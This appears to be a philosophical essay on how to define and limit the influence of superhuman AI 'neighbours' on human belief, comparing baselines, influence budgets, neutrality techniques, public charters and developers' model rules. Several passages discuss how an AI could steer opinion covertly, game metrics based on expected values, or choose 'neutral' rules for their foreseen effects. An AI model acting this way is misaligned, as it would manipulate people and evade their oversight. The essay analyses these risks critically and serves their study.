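A change of opinion that takes ten years, unlike one that takes a week, leaves time for newspapers to check claims, for opponents to reply and for voters to reconsider. Speed also seems easy to measure, since measuring it requires only a series of surveys.

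Surveys measure how fast opinion changes, whatever the cause. Using them alone to measure influence assumes that opinion would otherwise have stayed the same, which amounts to using the historical baseline with a more recent starting date. If neighbours secretly cure cholera, and so keep a town trusting its contaminated well, surveys would show hardly any change, although without the cure trust would have collapsed within weeks. Measuring the speed of the neighbours' influence would require subtracting the change that would have happened without them. Slow influence is also harder to notice, so a rule that limited only speed might encourage gradual drift that each generation takes for normal.

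A better measure compares the neighbours' claims with people's ability to examine them. If the neighbours publish 200 claims a month and human experts can check 20, 180 go unchecked. This measure does not require knowing what people would otherwise have believed. However, it covers only explicit claims, and the neighbours could improve the ratio by giving people checking tools that they would then have to trust.

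Reversibility concerns whether people could return to their earlier belief. The reference point is again in the recent past, and the earlier belief is not always worth returning to. Villagers who learn that a mushroom is poisonous, for example, will not easily go back to thinking it safe. It would be more useful to ask whether they would change their minds if they met good evidence that it was safe. They could accept a later test that overturned the warning if they understood the tests behind it, but not if the neighbours had trained them to treat every doubt as a temptation. This version compares people's readiness to revise a belief with a standard of good reasoning, so it needs no uninfluenced state of belief, though it does need agreement about what good reasoning is.

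Under a related requirement proposed by Kanwal and Tran, a system that is unsure what someone wants should favour keeping her options open and avoid leading her down a path that narrows her "evaluative or epistemic flexibility". This partly addresses the worry that people may accept a change that then makes them unwilling to undo it. But telling whether her flexibility has narrowed means comparing it with what she had before or might have had, and narrowing can be justified, as when a good education closes some questions for good reasons.

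### Ease of resisting

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, places influences on a continuum from coercion, which is fully controlling, to rational persuasion, which is fully noncontrolling. An influence in between is "substantially noncontrolling" if the person could easily avoid doing what the influencer wants if she did not want to do it. She must be able to notice the pressure and check the impulse it produces, and nothing in the situation can seriously weaken those abilities. Saghai's examples of things that weaken them include time pressure, fatigue, stress, distraction and submission to perceived authority.

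Two of Saghai's examples involve belief. In one, a campaign in Montana told students, accurately, that 81 per cent of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai counts the campaign's influence as easy to resist. He says it would not have been if the organisers had inflated the figure, because students expect such an authority to be truthful and so lower their guard. In the other, an investigator suggests to people that they loved asparagus as children. They form a false memory and then report liking asparagus more. Saghai classes the investigator's influence as substantially controlling.

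The test relies on a baseline in two places, though it seems to concern only a person's abilities. First, Saghai also requires that an influence leave her options intact, compared with her situation "prior to A's influence attempt". With permanent neighbours, that situation already includes every earlier attempt. Second, the test asks what she could do if she did not want to comply, which assumes that her wants are independent of the influence. If an influence works by changing what she wants, she has no contrary wish with which to resist it, a difficulty suggested by the title of a commentary by Bovens, *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*

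Saghai recognises a version of this problem. He says that the test does not apply when someone has no relevant preference or belief beforehand and an influence creates one. He doubts that this happens often with influences on health. It might happen constantly beside superhuman neighbours, because children born after contact will form their first beliefs about most things in surroundings that the neighbours have shaped. The historical and counterfactual baselines also work worst for these children.

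The ability to notice an influence may matter less than Saghai thinks. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) imagine a company whose cafeteria puts unhealthy snacks at eye level to increase sales. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and buys it. He does not know that anyone arranged the food to tempt him, and could not easily have found out, yet he seems to resist the arrangement without difficulty. De Marco and Douglas conclude that a person resists a nudge whenever she intentionally acts against what it is meant to make her do.

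This is convincing about snacks, but belief has no close equivalent, since people do not ordinarily choose what to believe. Someone with firm convictions may keep them under pressure that she never notices, as Jacob keeps to his diet. On a measure based on such cases, firm beliefs would count as easy to defend and tentative ones would not. The neighbours' effect would then count as mild on dogmatists and severe on open-minded people, even if both groups heard the same thing.

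Measuring interference by how easily people can resist an influence also fits badly with the purpose of a non-interference rule. On Saghai's continuum, rational persuasion involves no control, because the person accepts reasons she can assess. Honest arguments that could end humanity's religions would therefore count as no interference, unless people deferred to the neighbours instead of assessing the arguments. Such deference seems likely, but it would make nearly everything the neighbours said hard to resist, including a correct answer about the boiling point of water.

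### Tracing an influence

People can at least try to find out what the neighbours did. De Marco and Douglas distinguish three kinds of fact about a nudge, and the same distinction applies to a news service. For example, it is an *environmental fact* that a story about a canal appears first, an *effect fact* that readers tend to give more weight to whatever appears first, and a *nudger fact* that someone who knew this put the story there to influence them.

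With complete records of the neighbours' conduct and plans, we could establish the environmental and nudger facts without any baseline. An effect fact requires a baseline because it is the fact that a story's position makes a difference, and a difference is relative to some alternative. In their cafeteria example, De Marco and Douglas compare what diners choose with what they would have chosen if someone had distributed the food at random. A random order is easy to specify for a menu or a page of news, but much harder for a city.

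Traceability is still worth having because it lets people identify the party responsible and helps them measure effects against any baseline they later adopt. But it can also make influence harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas point out that if an employer explains the purpose of a default pension, the explanation may serve as a recommendation and make opting out harder. If superhuman neighbours added a notice reading "we placed this story first because we think it matters", the notice could influence people's beliefs more than the placement does.

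### Variety of belief

Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that access to generative AI improves individual creative work but makes the works more similar to one another. People's beliefs could also become more similar, and this would matter even if no individual were worse off, because a population that holds many views is more likely to contain someone who has noticed a shared mistake.

One simple measure is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. If a quarter of a town follows each of four religions, that chance is 75 per cent. If 70 per cent follow one religion and 10 per cent follow each of the others, it falls to 48 per cent. The figure is the same whichever religion gains, so the measure favours none of them. It can be calculated from a single survey.

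In the canal case, the chance of disagreement is 49.5 per cent under policy 1 and 45.5 per cent under policy 2, so policy 1 leaves more variety whatever the baseline. But whether policy 2 causes a *loss* of variety depends on the baseline. Policy 2 adds variety compared with having no neighbours, when the chance would be 42 per cent, but reduces it compared with the neighbours' customary conduct, when the chance would be 48 per cent.

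More variety in beliefs is not always better. Geologists' beliefs became less varied when they accepted that continents move. If the neighbours persuaded half of them that continents do not move, their beliefs would become more varied but less accurate. To tell a harmful loss of variety from ordinary learning, we would need to know how much agreement the evidence justifies, or how much people would have reached by themselves.

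### Combining the measures

A policy can reasonably be said to interfere less than another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on some. A worldwide programme of secret, rapid and irreversible indoctrination does worse on every measure than an encyclopedia that anyone may ignore. Many realistic choices will be less clear. A labelled broadcast might change opinion quickly but openly, while a change in what schools teach might work slowly but be hard to detect.

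Weighting each kind of interference would settle such cases, but the result would depend on the weights chosen. Suppose the broadcast scores 8 for speed and 1 for concealment, where higher is worse, and the change in schools scores 2 and 6. With equal weights the totals are 9 and 8, so the change in schools interferes less. If concealment counts double, the totals are 10 and 14, and the broadcast interferes less. Nothing about influence itself determines the weights, and people will choose them differently depending on whether they mainly fear having no time to respond or never finding out.

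Another way is to give each concern its own limit and forbid any policy that exceeds one. Kanwal and Tran, who use this structure, would limit conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper values, for example, and separately limit how far she would later reject the course her life had taken. A policy that did extremely well on the first would still be forbidden if it failed the second. Separate limits avoid the need to put speed and concealment on a common scale, but someone still has to set each limit.

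### An influence budget

The limit closest to a rule of non-interference is the one that Kanwal and Tran place on divergence from a reference policy, which they call bounded influence. At each time t, they take the person's expected preference state, θ, under the system's policy, π, and under the reference policy, π₀, and measure the distance, d, between the two:

Δ(t) = d( E[θ at time t under π], E[θ at time t under π₀] )

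The system must then keep the sum of these distances over the whole period within a budget, B, and each distance within a cap, δ_max.

Kanwal and Tran state this for preferences, but the calculation also works for belief. Suppose support for the canal would stay at 30 per cent for five years under the reference policy, but the neighbours' conduct raises it by 3 points a year, to 45 per cent. The yearly distances are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points, which add up to 45. If the neighbours had instead raised support to 45 per cent in the first year and held it there, the distance would be 15 points each year, or 75 in total. A budget of 50 would allow the gradual change and forbid the sudden one.

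Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each step to limit speed, but they define it as a limit on how far the person may be from the reference at any time. A cap of 16 points would therefore allow both courses above, including the jump of 15 points in one year. A limit on speed would have to cap the change in distance from one step to the next, which is 3 points a year in the gradual case and 15 in the first year of the sudden one.

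Lasting differences create another problem, because the budget counts a gap again every year that it lasts. A constant difference of one point would use up a budget of 50 in fifty years. If the neighbours taught people a useful truth that nobody would otherwise have discovered, the resulting gap would count against the budget every year until it ran out. Permanent neighbours would need a budget that renewed itself or counted only new divergence, but such a budget would let small changes accumulate, as they do under the stepwise baseline.

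The measure also compares only expected states. Suppose that under the reference policy everyone would think the canal as likely as not to be worth its cost. The neighbours instead toss a coin for each person to decide whether to make her certain that it is worth the cost or certain that it is not. Her expected degree of belief is still one half, so the measured interference is zero, even though the neighbours have divided the town into two camps that are certain of opposite answers. This would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which does not rely on averages.

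The choice of distance also matters. If support for one proposal rises from 50 to 60 per cent and support for another rises from 1 to 9 per cent, the first change is larger in percentage points. The second is larger in terms of odds, which grow almost tenfold, compared with an increase of half for the first. Kanwal and Tran leave open both the choice of distance and the size of the budget.

The reference policy matters most. A cap of 10 points forbids both canal policies when change is measured from a world without the neighbours. When it is measured from the neighbours' customary conduct, the cap allows policy 2 but forbids policy 1, even though policy 1 consists of saying less. Kanwal and Tran admit that the appropriate reference depends partly on culture and a person's stage of development. Their budget therefore sets a precise limit once a baseline is chosen, but doesn't settle what the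 baseline should be or who should choose it.

One could try to avoid this by limiting actions instead of their effects. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) offers a model of how that might work. It simulates two campaigns that try to change the opinions of a population of AI agents. Each campaign has a budget, and sending its message to one agent for one round uses one unit. Counting messages requires no baseline, but it doesn't measure their effect. To measure that, the study compares each run with a "Null" run that has the same topic, network and personalities. Researchers can't rerun the history of a real town to make the same comparison. A limit on messages would also be a weak constraint on superhuman neighbours, who might change more minds with one sentence than a human campaign could with a thousand, and who could also influence people without sending any message, for example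 by building a dam.

### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, defend a version of the degree view for present AI systems. They argue that no system can be perfectly neutral between political views, because the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance, the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human feedback also introduce biases that nobody knows how to remove completely. They still conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree".

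These arguments are of two kinds. In the first, neutrality is hard to reach, for example because training data are biased, but it remains a clear ideal to approximate. In the second, no point on the spectrum is neutral, so it is unclear what an approximation comes closer to. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate. Someone can therefore give up on neutral effects and still ask for neutral procedures, which have a clearer definition.

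Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques, and several turn out to be neutral in different senses instead of more or less neutral in the same one:

- *Refusal* means giving no answer to a political question, and *avoidance* means giving a related answer that does not address it.
- *Reasonable pluralism* means presenting every reasonable view.
- *Uniform neutrality* means answering in the same way whoever asks.
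- *Reflective neutrality* means matching the user's own bias.
- *Transparency* means disclosing bias, either in a single answer or across a whole system.
- *Neutrality through diversity* means having many systems with different biases.

Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. If a conservative and a liberal ask about a tax, uniform neutrality requires the same answer for both, while reflective neutrality requires different answers because it takes each user's present opinion as the baseline. Refusal resembles the inaction policy on a small scale, and it can do harm, for instance by leaving members of a minority ignorant of their rights. Even avoidance can accidentally suggest a baseline. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the system replies only with the current share, 30 per cent, the user may take the figure as an endorsement.

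The researchers rate each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives to users, and no technique does well on all five. They also tested models of the time. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 per cent. People can therefore measure this behaviour, although an AI model sorted the answers and human checkers agreed with it only about 75 per cent of the time on a small sample. The researchers also chose which technique was right for each type of question, so the scores measure how closely the models followed those choices.

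Uniform neutrality is the most useful of these techniques for a rule about belief, because an inspector could test it without knowing what anyone would have believed otherwise. The inspector could put the same question to the neighbours under a thousand different identities and compare the answers. Neighbours who passed could not tailor arguments to each listener's weaknesses, and such tailoring is one of the main reasons to fear a superhuman persuader. They could still tell everyone the same thing, true or false, and human beliefs would become more alike as more people consulted them.

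## Setting the baseline by rule or agreement

People could choose the reference policy that Kanwal and Tran's influence budget requires, much as legal systems set the boundaries between properties. The baseline would then be a convention, and nobody would have to discover what humans would have believed without the neighbours.

A dispute in American constitutional law shows how a convention of this kind can mislead. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' work to sixty hours a week. As Bernstein (2003) explains in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the judges' main error was to treat the market order of the common law as part of nature, though other critics have often accused them of activism. The judges used that order as their baseline, so a law that changed bakers' contracts looked like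 an intrusion and the contracts themselves looked like the absence of government, even though the rules of property and contract were also products of law.

Bernstein notes that scholars still disagree about what the error in *Lochner* was. *Liberty of Contract During Lochner Era* (2009) classes Sunstein's reading as a modern variant of the older view that the Court was protecting laissez-faire. Sunstein's point about baselines does not depend on the history, and conventional baselines can be useful even if he is right. A surveyed boundary between two farms is useful, for example, but neither farmer can defend its location by saying that the land naturally divides there.

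If the neighbours have always put trade stories first in a city's foreign news, a council that asks them to put war first may seem to be the one interfering. The city can keep the familiar order as its baseline, but it needs a reason to, for example that readers know the order and can take it into account.

A convention would answer the objection that a rule of non-interference has no content. Neighbours would follow the rule by doing what the convention prescribes, even though they would still influence people. We would still need to explain why anyone should accept the convention.

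### Fixed, public rules

The neighbours could bind themselves to rules that everyone can read and that rarely change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggested something similar in his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. He begins with the principle that courts follow earlier decisions. The usual rationale is that people can plan only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, the law gives people predictable surroundings in which to improve their own lives, and judges need not try to make the world perfect.

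Yudkowsky is concerned with help from a mind far more intelligent than the person it helps. Suppose an AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 and wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, but if you had done no work, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million. An AI that gave you $1,000,000 regardless, and left you to earn more, would have given you four thousand times as much. Yet on the view Yudkowsky seems to favour, it would have interfered less, because every dollar you earned would have made you a dollar richer.

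The same thing can happen with belief. Some neighbours might want at least 60 per cent of a town to support a new school, and publish just enough favourable material to reach that figure. Others might publish the same leaflet in every town, which always raises support by 10 percentage points.

| Support after the town's own debate | Final support with a target of 60 per cent | Final support with the standard leaflet |
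|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 60 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 58 per cent | 60 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 80 per cent |

If the debate alone would have produced 58 per cent, the neighbours with a target move opinion by only 2 points, while the leaflet moves it by 10. The leaflet therefore interferes more if interference is measured by how far opinion moves. But the neighbours with a target produce the same result whether the town's debate alone would have ended at 40 or 58 per cent, whereas the leaflet preserves that 18-point difference.

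A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested looking at what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. An inspector could apply the same test to belief by checking whether the neighbours publish more in towns that are less convinced. The inspector would not need to know what any town would have believed if left alone.

Yudkowsky's proposed solution is a world with improved rules that are stable and understandable enough for people to use for their own purposes. He observes that people would pray to anything that resembled a god, but nobody prays for gravity to ignore an aeroplane. They learn how gravity works and build accordingly. He claims only that any alternative ought to be at least as good as this, not that this is the best possible form of help.

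In the river town, such a rule might require the neighbours to publish their flood forecast every morning, whatever the townspeople believe. The forecast would influence people, but they could learn how reliable it was and use it as they use a barometer.

Vladimir Nesov takes the comparison with physics further in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's likely place in a world that superintelligent AIs control. He argues that people obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics does not coerce them. A superintelligence that arranged the whole world would therefore not necessarily take away people's decisions. Nesov describes non-coercion as an aim that depends on the world as it was before the superintelligence began arranging it. In his account, existing things persist and grow because they are already there, even if something better could replace them.

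For beliefs, this would make the historical baseline a starting point rather than a target. Geologists could change their minds about continents without anyone having to restore their old opinions. But the essay does not say which later changes count as developing earlier beliefs and which count as replacing them.

### Rules whose authors foresaw the effects

Superhuman neighbours could choose a rule in order to change what people believe, whereas nobody set the strength of gravity for that purpose. They could compare a hundred possible rules, forecast what people would believe under each, and adopt the one that produced the opinions they wanted. If they then followed it strictly for a century, nothing they did on any single day would give anyone grounds for complaint.

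Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gained his extra convictions in much the same way, by choosing the investigation well and then reporting honestly. A rule can therefore be fixed and public without being neutral.

Yudkowsky recognises the problem in his essay, where he considers an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 because it has foreseen that you will earn $999,750 and wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift is the same as before, but it is now objectionable on the same view that favoured the flat gift. So whether a rule can serve as background seems to depend partly on why its makers chose it, which is as hard to check as any other motive.

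A fixed rule makes long-term steering harder, because neighbours who set it once cannot keep correcting the course of opinion and would have to foresee all of it. This advantage disappears if the rule itself responds to opinion. "Publish more whenever support for the school falls below 60 per cent" is stable, public and easy to understand, but neighbours who followed it would still be correcting opinion each time support dropped too low. A rule meant as background should therefore not make the neighbours' conduct depend on what people believe. This restriction would exclude some useful conduct, such as correcting a dangerous rumour only in the towns where people believe it.

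People also have to be able to understand the rules. Another reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the improvements people want involve complicated everyday concepts, so applying the rules might take intelligence. For example, a ban on misleading people is easy to state, but someone has to decide what is misleading. People might then live under an alien mind's judgement while thinking of it as a law of nature.

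A participant in the same discussion replies that judges' reasoning is also complicated, but people can predict it because they reason in similar ways. The participant concedes that minds more intelligent than humans would be harder to predict even this way. Yudkowsky adds that modern legal systems already do badly by his standard, since nobody can know all the regulations.

### When influenced people choose

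If the problem is that the neighbours would choose rules for their effects, humans could choose the rules instead. They might adopt a charter that, for example, forbids unrequested political advice. Conduct that follows the charter would be the baseline, and people would revise the charter when it worked badly.

The objection is that this is circular. The neighbours have already influenced the beliefs of the people who write the charter. If they have convinced the writers that superhuman political advice is harmless, the writers will permit it, and the charter will classify it as non-interference.

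This objection is serious but easy to overstate. People who trust the neighbours' flood forecasts because the forecasts keep coming true have been influenced, and they are also right. As Vavova argued about beliefs in general, influence alone is not a good reason to think a belief mistaken. The objection works only if influence has biased people's choice of rules, for instance towards ones that suit the neighbours. Even then, it casts doubt only on the charter's authority, because a charter that people adopted under bad influence would still distinguish permitted from forbidden conduct.

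#### Choosing early

If people wrote the charter before the neighbours had much influence, they would know very little about what they were regulating. They might ban subliminal messages but not think to cover the choice of a factory site. An early charter would also bind people like Mira, who was born a century after contact, had no say in it, and may want a different relationship with the neighbours.

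It may already be late to choose a baseline without any machine influence. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists several Claude models among its contributors. Humans wrote most of the text, and nothing suggests that the models' part in it was harmful, but the human writers of these early rules did not work independently of the systems they were regulating.

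#### Choosing repeatedly

Regular revision lets people correct mistakes they made through ignorance. OpenAI regularly revises its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The company's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and it issued another in October 2026. Some changes in the first of these four came from a process for collecting public input. Many contributors to such a process presumably use the models already.

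Revising the charter repeatedly does not remove the neighbours' influence on the people revising it. Suppose that influence adds 4 points of unwarranted support for a looser charter before each revision. If nobody corrects this distortion, it will reach 40 points by the tenth revision. If debate at each revision removes half of the distortion before another 4 points build up, the total will never exceed 8 points. Repeated choice therefore works only if people can notice earlier mistakes, for example through good archives or critics who have had different contact with the neighbours.

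#### Requiring agreement across different influences

A charter could require the consent of several groups, such as people who consult the neighbours daily, people who rely on a rival system, and people who avoid both. None of these groups would be free of influence while living beside permanent neighbours, but they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a proposed clause would benefit only the neighbours, and each of three groups has a 0.2 chance of wrongly accepting it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three accept it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. If all three rely on the same misleading broadcast, the probability stays at 0.2. The protection comes from the groups having different influences, so it would weaken as human beliefs became more alike.

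Requiring agreement also blocks good clauses. If each group independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a good clause, all three will accept it only 73 per cent of the time. When the groups disagree, some rule still has to apply. If the neighbours' present conduct continues by default, neighbours who want to keep it need to win over only one group. The charter could instead make each permission lapse unless every group renewed it, so the neighbours would have to win over all three. Letting permissions lapse would be reasonable for political broadcasts but dangerous for a city's power supply.

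#### Judging from other possible lives

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov tries to put the choice beyond the superintelligence's influence. He starts from all the lives that one person could have led. What happens to her determines which of these lives she leads, but it doesn't change the collection as a whole. Nesov excludes some of them, such as those in which something rewrites her brain. The legitimate ones include lives without superintelligence or "supercompetent swindlers", and lives in which her thinking improves only in mild and benign ways. He defines her own decision as what she would decide across the legitimate lives, taken together.

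Someone still has to decide which lives are legitimate. Nesov says the person should mostly decide this herself, from within those lives, which would give "some sort of fixpoint". A collection of lives is a fixpoint if the person, living those lives, would select that same collection.

There may be more than one fixpoint. Suppose Ann would approve of whichever upbringing she had, religious or secular. In each kind of life, she would then select lives of the same kind. The religious lives would form one fixpoint and the secular lives another, and the result would depend on which lives Nesov's procedure started with. He leaves the details of the construction open.

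There is also a practical problem, since only a superhuman mind could work out what Ann would decide in all these lives, and she would have to take its word for it. Nesov accepts that Ann would have to reach her decisions largely without a superintelligence's help, because too much help would make them illegitimate.

### The power to break the rule

The neighbours could ignore even a well-chosen baseline. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that such power makes people unfree whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all his life, but only because his master allows it. Pettit calls this power to interfere in someone's choices at will "domination". He holds that interference need not dominate people if they control it, as citizens may control the laws that restrain them.

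Pettit's argument shows what the comparison with gravity leaves out, which is that the neighbours could drop their rule tomorrow. People can treat gravity as background because it cannot decide to stop, but such a rule is only a promise. Domination may also affect belief directly. People who know that their neighbours could reshape their opinions, or cut off their power supply, may avoid criticising them and gradually come to believe their own flattery.

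But if power alone is enough for domination, permanent superhuman neighbours will dominate people no matter how well they behave, and the objection gives the neighbours no guidance about how to act. It is more useful as a demand for institutions that reduce their power. For instance, rival neighbours could watch each other, or people could use guardian AIs of the kind Bostrom and Shulman suggest. Such checks have to withstand the abilities they are meant to restrain, and a court offers little protection against minds that could persuade its judges of almost anything.

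### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published rules on influence for their present systems. *Claude's new constitution* introduced Anthropic's document in January 2026. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the text. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Both companies accept that their models will influence people and try to limit how, rather than asking the models to leave people's beliefs alone.

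Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only through legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if the person would be upset to find out. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a system that talks to so many people could affect society far more than an individual. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions by default.

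OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale or "for undermining human autonomy". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 revision left these red lines unchanged. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revised text keeps objectivity as the default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, described the aim as avoiding "steering users with an agenda".

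OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should instead follow instructions within set limits. If this works, it removes one motive for interference, since a system that pursued the goal autonomously might try to improve people's beliefs without being asked.

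Neither company presents its provisions as baselines, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Provision | What it treats as the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: only legitimate means of persuasion | None, since it judges how the influence works |
| Anthropic: whether the person would be upset to find out | The person's own attitudes, once she knows |
| Anthropic: no unrequested political opinions | What most professionals who deal with the public do |
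| OpenAI: objectivity unless someone asks for a perspective | An objective answer, or the perspective requested |
| OpenAI: faithfulness to human intent | What people already want |
| OpenAI: few side effects, and reversible ones where possible | The situation before the model acts |

Professional reticence is a convention, and it needs a justification as much as the one in *Lochner* did. A doctor who keeps quiet about politics affects a few thousand patients at most. Anthropic's point about scale suggests a system used by millions may need a stricter standard. The convention could also change if people came to discuss politics mainly with AI systems.

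Asking whether someone would be upset has a different weakness, because influence can change what upsets her. If a neighbour has taught her to trust it completely, she may be delighted to learn how it did so. Someone may also be upset to discover that she lost her faith because of a perfectly honest argument. Anthropic offers the test only as a heuristic, and it is hardly reliable enough to be more than that.

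OpenAI's emphasis on intent works best when people formed their aims before the model could influence them. Infobae describes a model comparing job offers for someone who said earlier that she wanted predictable hours. The model may assume she still does, provided that it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. But if she has discussed her career with the model for ten years, it may have helped to form that wish, and her correction would draw on aims it had influenced.

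Neither document treats silence as a safe baseline for everything. Anthropic says that Claude can always obey its absolute prohibitions by refusing to act, but also that Claude should never assume an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. This handles the collapsing bridge case better than the formal inaction baselines do, because it doesn't treat inaction as harmless by default.

OpenAI's document also resembles Yudkowsky's proposal more than Anthropic's does, because it is closer to a set of public rules that people could learn and plan around. Anthropic says that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but it generally prefers to cultivate good judgement, which copes better with unforeseen cases. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. But OpenAI revised its document five times in fourteen months, so it is much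 less stable than gravity.

Both companies address power as well as conduct. Anthropic asks Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight. It also asks Claude to consider whether those who gain power remain subject to elections, courts and a free press, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. One of OpenAI's red lines is that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. But each company writes its own document and can rewrite it. The public can comment on the rules and stop using the models, but cannot veto what the rules permit, so Pettit's objection applies to the developers as well as to their systems.
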